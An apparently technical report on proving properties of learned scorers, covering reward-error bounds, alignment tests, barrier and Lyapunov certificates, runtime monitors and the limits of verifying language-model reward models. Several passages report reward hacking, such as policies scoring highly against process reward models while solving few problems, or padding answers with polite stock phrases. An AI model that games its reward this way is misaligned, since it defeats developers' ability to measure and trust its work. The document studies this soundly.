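The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. If the trained policy falls short of that by η, the possible loss grows by η.

The true reward is rarely available, so the bound is more useful for distillation, where the teacher's reward stands in for the true reward. If a verifier shows that the student's reward stays within ε of the teacher's, a policy optimised for the student's reward has a return at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible, as measured by the teacher's reward.

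The same bound applies to a Q function, but it requires much higher accuracy to be useful. If every Q value is within ε of the best achievable total, the highest-scoring action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This loss can recur at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Q values here range up to 100, so an error of 1, or 1% of the range, gives a bound of 200, which is twice the largest possible loss.

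### Average error and distances between rewards

A small average error gives no such bound. Suppose a robot can go to any of 10,000 places and stay there, and their true rewards per step are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The learned reward is exact except at the worst place, where it is 1 instead of 0, so the average error is 0.0001. A robot that maximises the learned reward goes to that place and stays, losing almost all of the 90 in total true reward it could have earned.

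An average error becomes informative if there is a limit on how far the robot's behaviour can move from the data. Suppose the trained policy and the best policy each visit every place at most ten times as often as it appears in the sample used to compute the average. Then the average error along either policy's path is at most 0.001, and the loss is at most 2 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.2. The example does not meet this condition, because the robot spends nearly all its time at a place that makes up one ten-thousandth of the sample.

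Errors in states that the agent cannot reach do no harm. Policies did well on the faulty grid reward from the first section because the agent could not erase the goal.

Comparing two rewards number by number can instead exaggerate their differences. The original and shaped battery rewards differ by 10 on one step but lead to the same behaviour. EPIC, a distance from Gleave and others (2020), first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, which also removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

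Correlation is a kind of average, so EPIC can miss rare errors. If all 10,000 places in the example carry equal weight, ρ is about 0.9993 and the EPIC distance is only about 0.02.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. For instance, if an action leads to one of two states at random, moving reward from one state to the other without changing the expected amount doesn't change the best policy, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero. They proved that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other. The upper bound includes a constant that depends on the environment and has to be large in environments like the one with 10,000 places.

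All of these distances require the true reward. Jenner and Gleave point out that without it, a developer can use EPIC to compare or cluster several learned rewards, but not to find out whether any of them is correct.

### A short test for alignment

Brown and colleagues ask whether a person can check a robot's reward without comparing it to her own everywhere. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward, and ε-aligned if the policy's value under that reward is within ε of optimal from every starting state. Their method applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

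One of their test environments is a grid with a green goal, white ground and blue water. The human's reward is 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue. Suppose that from some square, a dry route to the goal crosses four white squares, and a short cut crosses one white and one blue. The human prefers the dry route. If we ignore discounting, a robot with weights w_white and w_blue prefers it too when

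4·w_white > w_white + w_blue, or 3·w_white − w_blue > 0

This inequality divides the space of possible weights in half along a plane. A robot with weights of 10, −1 and −4 is on the right side, since −3 + 4 is positive, even though its weights are very different from the human's. Changing the second weight to −2 would put the robot on the wrong side, and it would swim.

Every state yields such an inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot whose weights satisfy all of these inequalities is aligned, but they don't prove that every robot whose weights violate one is misaligned. The inequalities have to be strict. If "more than" were replaced with "at least", a robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy them, even though it is indifferent between all actions and might do anything.

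Many of the inequalities are redundant, and linear programming can remove them. In the island grid, two questions are enough for any robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. The tester only has to compute these questions once.

The number of questions depends on what the robot can report:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed with k features |
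|---|---|
| The weights | 1 |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d different states |
| Preferences between pairs of paths | A number that grows logarithmically with the required precision |

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The human must know her own reward, the robot must share her features, and its answers must describe the reward it acts on. The robot must also act optimally for that reward. Without this last assumption, no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment. A robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action in some state has about one chance in a thousand of choosing the right action ten times in a row.

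Brown and colleagues tested the method on random grid worlds with 50 misaligned robots. Tests that used the weights or preferences between paths made no errors. They also tried three shortcuts that only check what the robot would do in selected states. The best of these was nearly perfect but occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Another needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The third checked every state where the choice of action matters a lot, so its tests became longer as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complicated.

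In a driving simulator, the tester did not know the human's reward and had to build the test from her preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. However, a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the human on a pool of more than 1,000 questions, so this result does not measure how well the robots drove. When the researchers supplied real preferences themselves, the best accuracy was 72% on a set chosen to be roughly half aligned. To decide which robots were aligned, they judged whether one trajectory from each looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified.

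They also prove that two questions can establish ε-alignment across all environments with the same states and reward, even if the reward is not linear. The tester builds two artificial environments in which the robot, in each state, can either stay put or gamble on being sent to the human's best state or her worst one. Suppose the human values a state at 0.6, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.55, so the robot should stay. In the second, the probability is 0.65, so the robot should gamble. If it does both, its reward for the state is between 0.55 and 0.65. If the robot passes in every state, its reward is always within 0.05 of the human's, and the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound limits the loss.

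Each "question" here asks for the robot's entire policy, so with 10,000 states the test involves about 20,000 choices. The tester must also be able to build any environment and must already know the human's value for each state.

### Barrier functions

Control engineers use scores whose required properties refer to the system's motion, so that proving them proves something about behaviour. A barrier function B gives every state a number and has to satisfy three conditions:

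1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

With the simplest choice, α(B) = B, the third condition means that B can decrease at a rate no greater than its current value. If B starts at 2, it is at least 2e^(−t) after t seconds. This lower bound is about 0.10 after three seconds and never reaches zero. B would have to become negative for the system to reach an unsafe state, so the system stays safe forever.

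Suppose a car moves towards a wall at v metres per second from a distance of d metres, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The distance d itself is positive whenever the car has not crashed, but it is not a valid barrier function. At 0.1 metres from the wall and 30 metres per second, d falls far too fast and no braking can prevent it. The function

B = d − v²/10

is valid, because v²/10 is the car's stopping distance. Under full braking, d falls by v per second, while the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so B stays constant.

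This proof shows that a safe action is always available, not that the car takes it. Vertovec and colleagues verify conditions like this, which require some permitted action to satisfy the inequality. The designer can add a filter that replaces any action that violates the inequality. Or she can put the trained policy into the third condition, so that the proof covers that policy without a filter.

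### Lyapunov functions and the need for a model

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a goal. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreases as the system moves. So a system that starts with V = 5 can never reach a state where V is 6, and it approaches the goal over time.

An exact value function can have a similar property. In the first section's example, the value rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the robot approaches the charging station where it earns a reward, so 1 minus the value falls at every step. A learned estimate that went from 0.81 to 0.79 to 1 would be quite accurate but would fail the condition.

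Outside disturbances can prevent a system from settling exactly. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore require V to fall only outside a small ball around the goal. For example, let a quantity x shrink at a rate equal to its own size, while a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.1 per second in either direction. With V = x², V falls by at least 0.04 per second whenever x is 0.2 or more from zero. From x = 1, V has to drop from 1 to 0.04, so x comes within 0.2 of the goal in at most 24 seconds and stays there. (In fact it gets there much faster, because V falls more quickly when x is large.)

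Barrier and Lyapunov conditions both involve a rate of change, which a verifier can compute only from a model of how the system moves, so the proof applies only to that model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, B = d − v²/10 no longer guarantees that the car can stop before the wall. At 20 metres from the wall and 14 metres per second, B is 0.4, so the car counts as safe, but it needs 39 metres to stop. The proofs about the aircraft networks used no model of motion, so they could not rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

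Wei and colleagues state that nobody can certify stability for an unknown system, but that a bound on the model's error is enough. If the system's true rate of change is always within a known distance of the model's prediction, the verifier can treat the difference as a disturbance. The guarantee is as strong as that bound, so if engineers estimated the bound from data with 95% confidence, the stability proof also holds with 95% confidence.

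### Sizes and times

Neural networks can represent barrier and Lyapunov functions for systems that are too complicated to solve by hand, but the networks then need to be verified. In 2025, Vertovec and colleagues verified six neural barrier functions with smooth tanh units by combining bounds on the network and its slope with linear bounds on the system's motion. Their branch-and-bound method had to split regions most finely where the score or the third condition was close to zero.

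The new method verified all six functions on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two of them, while dReal, a satisfiability solver for nonlinear arithmetic, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two more, and there are no dReal results for the remaining two.

The table combines some of these results with results for a satellite approaching another in orbit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, obtained the satellite results with SEEV, a verifier for barrier functions with ReLU units. The satellite's state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity.

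| Verifier | State dimensions | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, fastest case | 2 to 4 | 64 and 64 units | Proved in 1.7 seconds |
| Linear bounds, largest network | 2 to 4 | 128, 256 and 128 units | Proved in 145 seconds |
| Linear bounds, slowest case | 2 to 4 | 64 and 64 units | Proved in 36 minutes |
| SEEV | 6 | 2 layers of 8 units | Proved in 50 seconds |
| SEEV | 6 | 4 layers of 8 units | Proved in 253 seconds |
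| SEEV | 6 | 8 layers of 16 units | No answer in 2 hours |
| SEEV | 6 | 16 layers of 16 units | Refuted in 6 seconds |

Network size is a poor guide to verification time. The slowest case for linear bounds had a much smaller network than the largest one, but the verifier had to examine about 3 million regions, compared with about 9,000 for the largest network.

The number of dimensions has a stronger effect in theory. Wei and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on how many boxes their branch-and-bound method must examine. For a condition whose slope is at most 1, on a region with sides of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their simplest formula gives 200 boxes in two dimensions, 160,000 in four and 216 million in six.

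To reduce the number of boxes, the researchers train networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, from which they can also calculate limits on curvature and on how fast the curvature changes. Halving a box's width halves the uncertainty in a bound that uses only the slope limit, cuts it to a quarter if the bound also uses curvature, and to an eighth if it uses the change in curvature. Restricting the Lipschitz constant rules out fewer Lyapunov functions than one might expect, because V divided by any positive number is still a valid Lyapunov function. The researchers applied the method to six simulated systems, including a cart-pole, a quadrotor moving in two dimensions and a robot arm.

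Their algorithm can also report success once its upper and lower bounds are within the tolerance of each other. The condition may then still fail by less than the tolerance, so a designer who wants a strict proof has to verify a slightly stronger condition.

### Checking the conditions during operation

Verifying every state in advance wastes effort on states the system never visits. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the conditions while the system runs. If a grid needs 100 points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional space takes 10¹² points, while covering a single path takes about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but a program can calculate where the system might be in the next few seconds.

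In the satellite example, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. At each step, a monitor uses the satellite's equations of motion and maximum thrust to calculate a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set horizon. If that region contains no unsafe states, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the boundary where B = 0 and verifies the barrier conditions on the part inside the region. This is quick because the conditions are linear for each combination of unit states. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning and a backup controller can take over. The monitor does not need access to the main controller.

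The researchers used 323 starting states and horizons of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. For the network with eight layers of 16 units, on which SEEV had timed out, the monitor found violations from 5 starting states with a horizon of 40 steps and from 164 with a horizon of 200. These violations prove that the barrier function is invalid, but not that the satellite would have reached an unsafe state, because the monitor checks every thrust the satellite could apply, including many that its controller would never command.

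A pass guarantees only that the conditions hold until the end of the horizon, so the horizon has to be long enough for the backup controller to act. If the satellite is close to the boundary, a warning may come too late, and the monitor has more pieces of boundary to check. The guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next observation. The average check takes 16 milliseconds, well under the 0.1 seconds between observations, but an occasional check could still take longer than that.

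## How much can be proved about the reward models that train language models?

The scorers in the proofs so far take a handful of numbers as inputs. A reward model for training a language model takes a prompt and an answer, both of them text, and published proofs do not yet reach a full-sized one. Most of these models are language models with a different last layer, which outputs a score:

r = w·h(text) + b

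Here h(text) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Nadaf (2026) examined one open example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in *reward-lens*. It passes the text through 32 layers to produce an h of 4,096 numbers. The final linear layer, made up of w and b, therefore has only about 4,100 of the model's 7.5 billion parameters. Linear models are the easiest kind to verify, but the rest of the network determines h.

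### Why the earlier methods stall

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The largest safety certificates in the verification competition have about 4,000 parameters, and the Skywork model has about two million times as many. The Skywork model is also about 54 times as large as the competition's largest network, for which the proofs concern small changes to single images.

Attention also makes verification difficult. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, updates its vector for each word with a weighted average of vectors from other words. The weight on word i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ), where q depends on the word whose vector is changing and kᵢ depends on word i. Both vary with the text, so the solver must handle products of unknowns, exponentials and a division. Splitting on units makes a ReLU network linear, but no amount of splitting does this for attention.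 The solver can still use linear bounds for attention, but they tend to get looser with every layer.

Texts also vary in length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always give the right answer, while the problem for networks with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete. Limiting the length makes the set of texts finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) still allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set.

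The hardest problem is writing the specification. Robustness for the loan scorer meant that applicants within 4 units of each other got similar scores. For text, a good reward model should score "You can take these tablets with alcohol" and "You cannot take these tablets with alcohol" very differently, although they differ by only three letters. It should also give a paraphrase nearly the same score as the original, even if every word has changed. Jiang and colleagues mention counting edits as one possible measure of distance, but say that how to define robustness for sequences is still an open question.

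A verifier could instead allow small changes to the vectors that represent the words. But most points near a word's vector represent no word, and a paraphrase of a different length doesn't count as near the original. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection to Lipschitz bounds on language models, because these bounds apply to changes in vectors, not strings. The bounds also multiply across layers, so if each of 32 layers could double a difference, the overall bound would be about 4.3 billion. Training can lower the bound, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this prevents the network from focusing sharply on a few relevant words.

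Monotonicity has a similar problem, because a reward model that reads text has no input for helpfulness or honesty, as the loan scorer has for income. A designer can write a formula about something countable, such as "adding words never raises the score", but that would be a bad specification because adding a missing step to a proof should raise the score. A formula for "more helpful" would need a function that measures the helpfulness of any text, and nobody has one.

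A developer can today prove a property over a finite list of texts by running the model on every one. For example, a template with three blanks and 100 permitted phrases for each produces a million texts. If she scores them all, she can establish that changing the name in the first blank never moves the score by more than 0.1. The result covers only that template, on the software and hardware she used.

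### How far proofs about transformers reach

Researchers have used solvers on parts of transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies circuits, which are small sets of connections that perform a task when the rest of the network is switched off. One task is to choose the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one. Another is to choose the matching closing bracket, square or curly.

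In a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, each task has 128 possible inputs. A solver proved that the model's circuits follow the intended rule on all of them, that irrelevant content doesn't affect the decision, and that every connection in a circuit matters for at least one input. It also proved that the decision stays the same when each number in the final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

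The last property is easy to check because the final layer is linear. Suppose the double quote leads the single quote by 3 points, and the absolute differences between their weights add up to 200. Changing each number in the vector h by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most 200ε, so the decision cannot change if ε is below 0.015. The same calculation would work for the gap between two answers' rewards, but it would also cover only changes to h, not changes to the text.

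The method did not transfer directly to a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Somani searched for circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. A bracket circuit that was right on every prompt in the first set got 247 of 256 new ones right, and a later version got 255 of 256. The final version was right on all 512 new prompts, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that compute the weighted averages.

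For quotation marks, Somani therefore changed the model to make it easier to verify. He removed the normalisation steps, which divide by a quantity that depends on the text, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that select words by fixed rules. He then tuned only the parameters inside the replaced heads. One of the two heads was unnecessary. The resulting circuit has three connections, and verifying the same four properties on 1,280 listed prompts took 67 seconds.

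Somani states that the proof covers the rebuilt circuit, not the original model, and that there is a known counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts. Even before the tuning, the full model chose the right mark on 1,256 of the prompts with both heads switched off, so it has another way of doing the task. Running the circuit on all the prompts would have been enough to show which mark it chooses. The solver extended the check to a continuous range of internal changes.

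Jiang and colleagues verify programs instead of networks. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language that can count earlier symbols in a string and compare the counts. To check that brackets match, for example, a program counts opening and closing brackets, rejects the string if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, and accepts it if the totals are equal at the end. Theoretical work suggests that C-RASP captures the patterns that transformers can learn on short strings and apply to longer ones. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, so that existing Lustre tools can prove properties for strings of every length.

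In one application, a search learns a program from labelled examples, and the verifier checks that the program never accepts a string that a given specification rejects. Each counterexample becomes a new training example. The resulting program resembles a verified text scorer that outputs only 0 or 1. The method worked within 300 seconds for 11 of 18 test languages, but these languages were patterns such as "more a's than b's", and the search learned the programs directly from the examples rather than extracting them from a trained transformer.

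Agarwal and colleagues start from a transformer. They rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then approximate that network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Many verification methods exist for such automata. Building the automaton requires a table with one row and one column for every string of tokens up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows. They say this growth has kept them from trying the method on real models.

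| What the proof concerns | Size | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that choose a closing quote or bracket | Model with about 8,000 parameters | 128 per task |
| A rebuilt circuit that chooses a closing quote | Three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small | 1,280 listed prompts |
| C-RASP programs that accept or reject strings | A few rules | Strings of every length |
| An automaton that approximates one attention layer | Not yet tried on a real model | Strings up to a chosen length |

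### A score built from named features

If the whole network is out of reach, a designer might try to make its last stage more informative. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do this with a model called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. SARM cuts a language model off at its middle layer, attaches the autoencoder there, and computes the reward as

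r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any text. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature after reading passages that activate it. Feature 17289, for instance, is "harmful actions and advice" and has a negative weight.

This design did not reduce benchmark performance. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, and training that layer with the rest of the model, reduced the score to 68.4. As the first section noted, differences of this size on RewardBench 2 are weak evidence about the policies that the reward models would produce.

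The negative weight on feature 17289 does not prove that more harmful advice never raises the score. Even the narrower claim that strengthening the feature never raises the score is guaranteed only while the same features stay active, because SARM keeps only the strongest ones. Suppose it kept just one. Feature p has weight 1 and strength 5, and feature q has weight 0.1 and strength 4, so the score is 5. If q rises to 6, it displaces p and the score falls to 0.6, although q's weight is positive. Similarly, a feature with a negative weight can raise the score by displacing one whose weight is more negative.

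A proof about the last layer also doesn't cover how the model turns text into features. Suppose we add a last layer with w = 1 and b = 0 to any scorer with output h. That layer is monotone in its only feature, h, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whether h is a careful assessment of the answer or a count of its exclamation marks.

SARM's published examples suggest that this gap matters in practice. Feature 60427 has a positive weight and is described as "ethical considerations", but one passage that activates it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might therefore raise its reward by ending every answer with a polite stock phrase. Feature 13950, described as "derogatory and offensive", activates on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Training also changed the layers below the autoencoder but left the autoencoder frozen, so its input vectors now come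 from a different network than the one it was fitted to.

The researchers tested the effect of one safety-related feature on real texts by multiplying its weight by a constant. This raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left the other scores largely unchanged. The result is useful evidence about the benchmark's texts, but it doesn't prove anything about other texts.

### Contribution and cause

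Nadaf tested whether a linear breakdown of the reward identifies the parts of the network that matter. In a transformer, each attention block and each feed-forward block adds a vector to a running total, and h is the final total. The reward is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each block, one from the original word vectors, and the constant b.

A block's contribution can be very different from the effect of removing it. Suppose block 1 outputs 0.1, which is added directly to the reward, and block 2 multiplies that output by 50 and adds the result, 5. The breakdown lists a contribution of 0.1 for block 1 and 5 for block 2. But removing block 1 would lower the reward by 5.1, because block 2 depends on it.

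Nadaf measured each block's effect by replacing its output for a preferred answer with its output for a rejected one and recording how much the reward changed. He then ranked the 64 blocks by contribution and by effect. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, another reward model. On one pair of answers in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60, but the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.31.

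Each mean covers only three pairs of answers, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125, so the exact values could easily change with more data. Part of the mismatch is expected, because replacing the first block's output for the whole text is nearly the same as replacing the text itself. Still, none of the six comparisons shows the strong positive correlation that would justify using contributions as a substitute for effects.

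The finding does not directly refute SARM, because Nadaf tested blocks, not autoencoder features. SARM computes the score directly from the features, so changing zᵢ by 1 does change the score by wᵢ if the active features stay the same, but it is still unknown what changes zᵢ.

### Guarantees that resemble proofs about the scorer

Several methods give bounds or certificates for reward models or language models but prove nothing about the score over a set of texts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, which certifies that a decision is robust to changes in the reward model's last layer. During training, a policy generates several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

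With a linear last layer, the advantage is w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of h over the group. If the weights move by a distance of at most τ, the advantage changes by at most τ times the length of h − h̄. Its sign therefore can't flip as long as τ is below

Δ = |advantage| / length of (h − h̄)

Suppose that w = (1, 0.2), b = 0, and the group contains three answers:

| Answer | h | Score | Advantage | Length of h − h̄ | Δ |
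|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 3 | (2, 4) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the weight error the designer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.4, the multipliers are about 0.29, 0.53 and −1. Training now makes answer 3 less likely, even though it scored above average, because a small change in the second weight would put it below average.

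In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model used as the judge scored the SignCert-PO policy's summary higher than a human-written one in 60.0% of cases, compared with 21.0% for the standard method. On a different model with 1.5 billion parameters, SignCert-PO did not beat the standard method, scoring 66.0% against 66.9%, and a competing method reached 78.3%. Both SignCert-PO and the standard method collapsed when the penalty for moving away from the original model was very weak.

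The certificate treats h as given. If the network represents a confident falsehood as a good answer, every nearby w may give it a high score, and Δ will be large. Ono and colleagues checked whether Δ also predicts stability when all of the reward model's parameters change. The rank correlation was 0.72, which supports using Δ as a rough guide but doesn't extend the certificate to such changes.

PAC-Bayes bounds limit a model's average error on new data. A standard version says that, with probability 1 − δ, the average error is at most

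training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training examples and KL measures how far training moved a distribution over models from one chosen in advance. With 100,000 examples, a KL of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.16. A scorer with a training error of 5% would then have an average error of at most 21%. The bound doesn't say where the errors are, and a search for high scores will look for them. It also assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the scorer will be used.

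*VeriBound* tries to relax the last assumption for process reward models trained on formal logic and then used on ordinary reasoning. Its error bound is a sum that includes the share of wrong labels and the distance D between the two distributions of reasoning steps. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of steps. If 95% of the training steps contain logical notation but only 5% of the ordinary steps do, D is at least 0.9, and the bound can't guarantee an error below 90%, however many examples there are.

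Sampling can bound how often a language model gives harmful answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) is about the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, as judged by a given classifier. If 1,000 independent answers are all harmless, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, puts that probability at no more than 0.53%, with 99% confidence. This limit applies only to that prompt and those settings. In the paper's example, raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the number of harmful samples from zero to four.

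They also compute a lower limit that has no statistical uncertainty. Suppose a harmful answer begins with three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, and the classifier labels this opening as harmful. The opening has a probability of 0.0001, so p is at least 0.0001. A search steers towards harmful openings, but the calculation uses the original model's probabilities, so a limit from a poor search is lower than it could be but still valid. A lower limit on harm can reveal a problem, but it can't show that a model is safe. If the classifier is a learned model, its mistakes affect both limits.

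Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a mathematical argument, including arguments about reward learning. For example, suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true rewards r*, and that a trained model r predicts their choice probabilities correctly for every pair of answers to a prompt. The formula then makes r(A) − r(B) equal to r*(A) − r*(B), so the learned and true rewards differ only by a constant. Lean can confirm that this conclusion follows. It can't confirm that the model fits every pair, which is exactly what is in doubt for answers that nobody has compared. (The guarantee about adding a vote in preference learning had a similar condition, that training had reached a minimum of the loss.)

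| Guarantee | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO | Changes to the last layer's weights that could flip an advantage | h is right and stays fixed |
| PAC-Bayes | Average error on new data | Independent examples, from the distribution in use or a known distance from it |
| Sampling interval | Probability of harmful answers to one prompt, at a stated confidence | Independent samples and a correct classifier |
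| Exact lower limit | The same probability, from below | A correct classifier, and no harmful opening that later becomes harmless |
| Lean theorem | Errors in the reasoning from premises to conclusion | The premises, such as a perfect fit to every pair |

### What robustness tests have found

Without proofs, developers rely on tests. Tests from 2026 suggest that reward models are more robust to ordinary variation than to inputs found by an optimiser. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording barely changed the scores, but policies trained against process reward models earned high scores while solving few of the problems.

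Ono and colleagues tracked a reward model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the judge, as the policy moved away from the original model. Accuracy fell towards 50%, or chance level, with the standard training method but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. Accuracy measured before policy training is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model scores the answers it later receives.

Weaknesses can also differ between models. In Nadaf's tests, the Skywork model gave lower scores to confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher scores to both. However, he used only two pairs of answers for each trait, so the results justify larger tests but don't reliably describe either model.

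### Replacing the scorer with a program

For some tasks, a developer can avoid these problems by computing the reward with a program. If the program compares the final number in an answer with a stored solution, the property "a wrong final number gets no reward" holds for every possible text, as long as the program reads the number correctly and the stored solution is right.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model in this way and reported in 2025 that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. It avoided learned reward models for this training because the policy might exploit them. For R1, its general-use model, DeepSeek used learned reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness because it had no program that could do so.

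A checking program can also check too little. If a piece of code gives the wrong output on 1% of inputs and the checker runs it on 20 random ones, the code passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes with it. A policy trained against the checker can learn to rely on either weakness, as it can with a learned scorer. But a developer can read the checking program, work out what it fails to check, and add tests.

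A compromise is to let programs label the training data for a learned scorer. FOVER, the method that *VeriBound* analyses, uses the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label each step in logic problems and formal proofs as right or wrong, then trains a process reward model on these labels. Its developers found that the model also became better at spotting errors in ordinary mathematics and in reasoning about everyday text, where neither tool can check the steps. This approach improves the training data but doesn't make the scorer easier to verify, because a learned network still produces the scores on new text.

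## Which tasks can a system with a provable scorer be used for?

A proof helps with a task only if the task provides the inputs a verifier needs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For a learned scorer, these requirements lead to four conditions.

The scorer's inputs have to be named, measured quantities, because the specification refers to them. "More debt never raises the score" is meaningful only if debt is an input. The measurements also have to be accurate. If an applicant who owes $40,000 reports $10,000, the proof applies only to the figures she reported.

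Experts must be able to state the property before they see the model. Otherwise they may describe whatever the model does. Someone who plotted the loan scorer's output against debt might write "debt lowers the score until debt exceeds income by 20, then raises it". A solver could prove this, but the specification would contain the model's mistake.

The model has to be small enough, or have enough structure, for a solver to finish.

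Proving a claim about outcomes also requires a model of the environment. A solver can prove from the scorer alone that braking always gets the highest score when a car is close to a wall. To prove that the car never hits the wall, the solver also needs a model of how well the brakes work.

### Four tasks compared

Lending meets most of these conditions, and US law supplies a property to verify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment, as long as the system does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, defined as 62 or older. For the loan scorer, one way to write the rule is s(i, d, a) ≥ s(i, d, a′) whenever a is at least 62 and a′ is below 62. The scorer satisfies this because age lowers the score only for applicants under 30.

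Some lenders use a separate scorecard for each age group, so they have to compare two models. BankersOnline, a trade site, describes a 63-year-old who fails the scorecard for her age group but would have passed the one for younger people. Suppose the older group's card is 38 + 0.6i − 0.3d and the younger group's is 40 + 0.5i − 0.3d. Older applicants then score higher than younger ones with the same finances when income is above 20, and lower when it is below 20. Commentary from the CFPB, the regulator, forbids a negative value for the age of elderly applicants "as a class". This could refer to every elderly applicant or to the group on average, and someone has to decide which before a solver can check the scorecards against the rule.

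Provenir's *Constraining Machine Learning Credit Decision Models*, a software vendor's guide, recommends monotonicity constraints as a first step, on the grounds that departures from monotonicity seldom reflect a real pattern. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* cautions that the constraints may affect a model's performance and therefore who gets credit.

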